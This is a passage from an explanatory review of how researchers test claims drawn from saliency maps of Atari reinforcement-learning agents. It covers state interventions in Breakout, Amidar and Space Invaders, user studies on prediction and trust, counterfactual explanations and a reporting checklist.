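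A simple experiment may be enough to test a claim, as the three tested claims show. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps suggested that an agent had memorised its route, so the researchers put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent did not collect it. In Space Invaders, an agent that liked to shoot from the far left kept doing so after the researchers inverted the enemy formation, and it failed to clear the ships. In Seaquest, researchers suspected that an agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, and when they watched it play, they found that it died mostly of suffocation. All three experiments supported the original suspicion, although researchers may be less likely to publish an explanation that fails its test.

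To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form with three parts, each of which can be wrong separately: a set of salient concepts, a representation the agent has supposedly learned, and the resulting behaviour. In this form, the tunnel claim is that *bricks* are salient, so the agent has learned to *identify a partly complete tunnel*, which results in *moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it*.

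### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

Saliency methods change pixels, but most claims are about things in the game. The game draws the screen from an internal state, which includes the position of every brick, so blurring a brick changes the picture but leaves the brick in place. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the internal state. They prefer edits that preserve the concept in question, such as moving a tunnel sideways. An edit can also change too much, as when moving the player alters its distance from everything else.

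They tested three claims on agents trained with A2C. To test the first, about tunnels, they shifted the bricks sideways, expecting the tunnel to stay about as salient if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left to see whether their position explained the difference, but the original pattern did not return.

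This result counts against the agent having a general concept of tunnels, but not decisively. Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency of the tunnel rather than where the agent sent the ball. A network could aim at tunnels on both sides and still produce saliency maps in which the tunnel is brighter on one side.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One possible reason is that the game is deterministic, so the agent could use the score to tell how far along its route it is. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 samples of the first 1,000 time steps. The table shows how closely changes in reward tracked changes in the score's object saliency, computed by masking the score.

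| Displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at a value from 0 to 200 | 0.041 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 |

The agent's reward changed under every intervention, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. Even the largest correlation means that changes in saliency account for only 0.274² = 7.5% of the variation in reward changes. (The paper's text calls all but one of the correlations statistically insignificant, but its appendix shows that only the one for the fixed score is. With 1,000 time steps, even a weak correlation can be significant, so their small size matters more.)

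Changing the score made the agent play worse, which confirms what the map indicated, that the policy depends on the score. But the map did not show how the policy uses it. The agent may use the score to tell where it is on the route, or unfamiliar digits may disrupt the network. To distinguish these explanations, one could display a score from a different point on the route and check whether the agent makes the turn that belongs to that point.

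The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object saliency showed no consistent relation to distance. Under the blur method, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. (The paper's text reports no correlation for this method, but these figures are in its appendix.) When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations for the blur method ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Distance therefore probably did not make the enemies salient. Something that varies with distance, such as location in the maze, may explain the pattern in ordinary play.

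These case studies use one arbitrarily chosen type of agent and two games. They show that plausible readings of saliency maps can fail, but not how often they do.

### A procedure for testing a claim

Insertion and randomisation tests check whether a map reflects the network. Testing what someone concludes from the map requires a different, five-step procedure. The example is the tunnel claim, with invented results.

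1. **State the claim.** The agent recognises a gap in the bricks and sends the ball towards it.
2. **Name the result that would refute it.** If moving the gap from the right of the wall to the left raises the share of shots that hit the left third by less than 10 percentage points, the claim is wrong. Setting the threshold beforehand prevents the tester from counting any small change as a success.
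3. **Intervene on the state.** Save the game just before the agent hits the ball. Make two copies that differ only in the position of the gap, with the same number of bricks missing, and let the agent play until the ball reaches the wall.
4. **Repeat across states and seeds.** Suppose that, over 200 saved states, 30% of shots hit the left third when the gap is there and 12% when it is on the right. The difference is 18 points with a standard error of about 4, so the 95% interval runs from 10 to 26 points. This supports the claim for one agent. A claim about agents trained this way needs the same test on several agents with different random seeds.
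5. **Compare with a random attribution.** In each state, move the object that the map ranks highest, then restore the state and move an object that a random map ranks highest. If both changes redirect the ball equally often, the map provided no useful guidance, even if the claim is true.

The test can also suggest a better explanation. If the agent hits the left third 20% of the time wherever the gap is, it may just have a habitual shot. Even a positive result doesn't rule out other explanations. One of the surveyed papers speculates that its agent has no concept of a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". Giving the agent a choice between a deep gap and a wide, shallow dent would help distinguish the two explanations.

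The procedure works best in a simulator with an editable state. Without one, a tester can edit the pixels, which is riskier and takes more work, or move real objects in front of a robot. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions work poorly on agents with memory, because the agent may still hold information from before the change. For these agents, the tester should restart the episode for each intervention.

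### Describing, predicting and trusting an agent

User studies measure whether saliency maps help people, but a map may help someone describe an agent without helping them predict its behavior, and it may raise their trust without helping them do either.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people without AI training. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four objects an agent in a simple strategy game would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, and one saw both. The instructions described the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which invites viewers to treat saliency as gaze.

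At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. People who saw reward bars did better than those who did not (p = 0.012), while the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The agent expected penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies, and all eight participants who noticed this flaw had seen the bars. Ten of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death had seen saliency maps, but this is weak evidence that the maps helped, because about half of all participants saw them.

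Predictions did not clearly improve. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group got better over time. When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, no group did better than guessing. In three other decisions, participants with no explanations were the most accurate and those with both were the least. Some participants tried to account for all the information at once, while those without explanations used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

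Other studies of prediction are also discouraging. Iyer and colleagues found their object maps and plain screenshots equally helpful for predicting a Pac-Man agent's moves. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that maps helped people learn some of the features an image classifier was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

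In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify an agent's goal from explanations of single decisions. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life quickly. One hundred participants chose among these four goals, so guessing would score 25%.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
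|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers per method, the saliency result is indistinguishable from guessing. For every goal, the most popular answer with SARFA was wrong. Participants were confident or very confident in 47% of their SARFA answers, but only 24% of those answers were correct. Participants felt they understood the written descriptions almost as well as the videos, but they did far better with the videos.

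The task puts SARFA at a disadvantage because SARFA explains one action rather than a long-term goal, so the low score does not show that its maps were wrong. It does show that people readily infer a goal from a map that doesn't reveal one, and that asking them whether they understand will not expose the mistake. This matters for newer work that relies on ratings, such as *CausalXRL* (2026), in which participants gave an average rating of 4.00 to the statement that they could anticipate the agents' next moves. That rating measures how predictable the agents seemed, not how well people predicted them. Qian and colleagues sensibly measured comprehension and trust in separate tasks.

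Trust in an agent is useful only when it matches what the agent can do. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) compares its results with an earlier study of saliency maps, in which 133 people watched short clips of three Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards. In that study, the choice of clips mattered more than the addition of maps. In one task, participants selected the objects that mattered most to each agent. With randomly chosen clips, the average score was 1.5 without maps and 0.73 with them. With clips chosen for their importance and variety, it was 2.5 without maps and 2.55 with them. In another task, participants chose which of two agents should play on their behalf. With the better clips, about 70% of the choices were correct whether or not people saw maps.

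### Counterfactual explanations and a flawed agent

A counterfactual explanation shows a slightly different state in which the agent would act differently. It is more like an experiment than a heat map is, because it links a specific change to a specific action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network to generate such states for Space Invaders.

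One study trained a normal agent and one that could not see its own ship. Both scored about the same, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching. Sixty participants first watched a video of each agent and tried to pick the flawed one. They then studied 20 counterfactuals with the changes highlighted and answered again. Half saw generated images, and the other half saw the most similar frame, from a set of 25 million real ones, in which the agent took a different action.

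| Counterfactual | Picked the flawed agent before | Picked it after | Named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Similar real frame | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had identified the flaw from the videos. The real frames were realistic but often differed from the original in many ways at once, which confused people. The drop from 63% to 47% is not statistically significant, but those frames clearly did not help most people.

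The generated images helped people find the flaw even though most of the images were wrong. When Huber and colleagues fed them back to the agents, only 18% of the images for the normal Space Invaders agent and 17% of those for the flawed one produced the intended action, so they were unreliable explanations of individual decisions. They suggest that people succeeded because the images for the flawed agent, which could not see its ship, often changed other objects but never moved the ship. A flaw that involves misusing an object rather than ignoring it might be much harder to spot this way.

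Huber and colleagues built a counterfactual generator that produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent. They asked people to identify the most important object for each of three Pac-Man agents. The average total score was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with the new method. But neither method helped people choose the agent that would score more or survive longer, which also requires knowing which strategy works best in the game. The new method helped people understand the agents better but didn't make them more satisfied. People can therefore underrate helpful explanations in self-reports, not just overrate useless ones.

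None of these experiments compares saliency maps and counterfactuals on the same flawed agent with the same participants. Maps did help people recognise a fragile agent in the hint-pixel test of Greydanus and colleagues, but the hint pixels were in a separate strip of the screen. Maps may be better for detecting that an agent uses a suspicious extra input, and counterfactuals for detecting that it ignores an input it should use.

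### Saliency maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps, but for exploring an agent's behaviour rather than explaining it. A map can draw attention to something nobody thought to test, as it did with the score in Amidar.

In a made-up example, a game has 100 objects, and five of them affect a certain decision. Testing ten objects at random would find 0.5 of the five on average. If an attribution map's top ten include four of them, testing those ten would find all four. The map is wrong about six of its ten suggestions, so it is a poor explanation but an efficient guide for experiments. This benefit depends on running the tests, and researchers did not run them for 43 of the 46 surveyed claims.

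Beylier and colleagues similarly argue for using maps more systematically, because studies typically produce them for a single agent in a few states and interpret them by eye. Averaging maps over many states and agents, as they did before recolouring the bricks in Breakout, lets researchers measure patterns instead of relying on impressions.

### What to report with an attribution

Other researchers can test a claim only if they know how its author computed the attribution. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this purpose. The table applies it to policy C from the lane-marker example, whose attributions for p, v and m are 0, −0.5 and −2.

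| Item to report | Policy C |
|---|---|
| Model, training and explained output | Steering command of −2.5 at p = 1, v = 0.5, m = 1; trained with the marker in the right place |
| Definition of features and display | Three sensor readings; signed values, not rescaled |
| Baseline | Training states, where each reading averages zero |
| How the method removes features | Independent replacement |
| Path or choice of coalitions | All eight coalitions |
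| Axioms that hold | Efficiency, symmetry, nullity and linearity |
| Samples, seeds and uncertainty | Exact calculation, so no sampling error |
| Sanity check | Randomising the weights changes the attributions |
| Faithfulness and stability | Lowering m by 2 raises the command by 4, as predicted; nearby states get similar attributions |
| Known failure modes | p and m are duplicates in training, so the method queries states that never occur there |

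The checklist covers predictive models in general and has no item for the conclusion a study states in words. A study could complete all ten items and still claim that the vehicle "understands lane markings". For policies, it would help to add items for the exact claim, the result that would refute it, and what happened when someone moved the marker.
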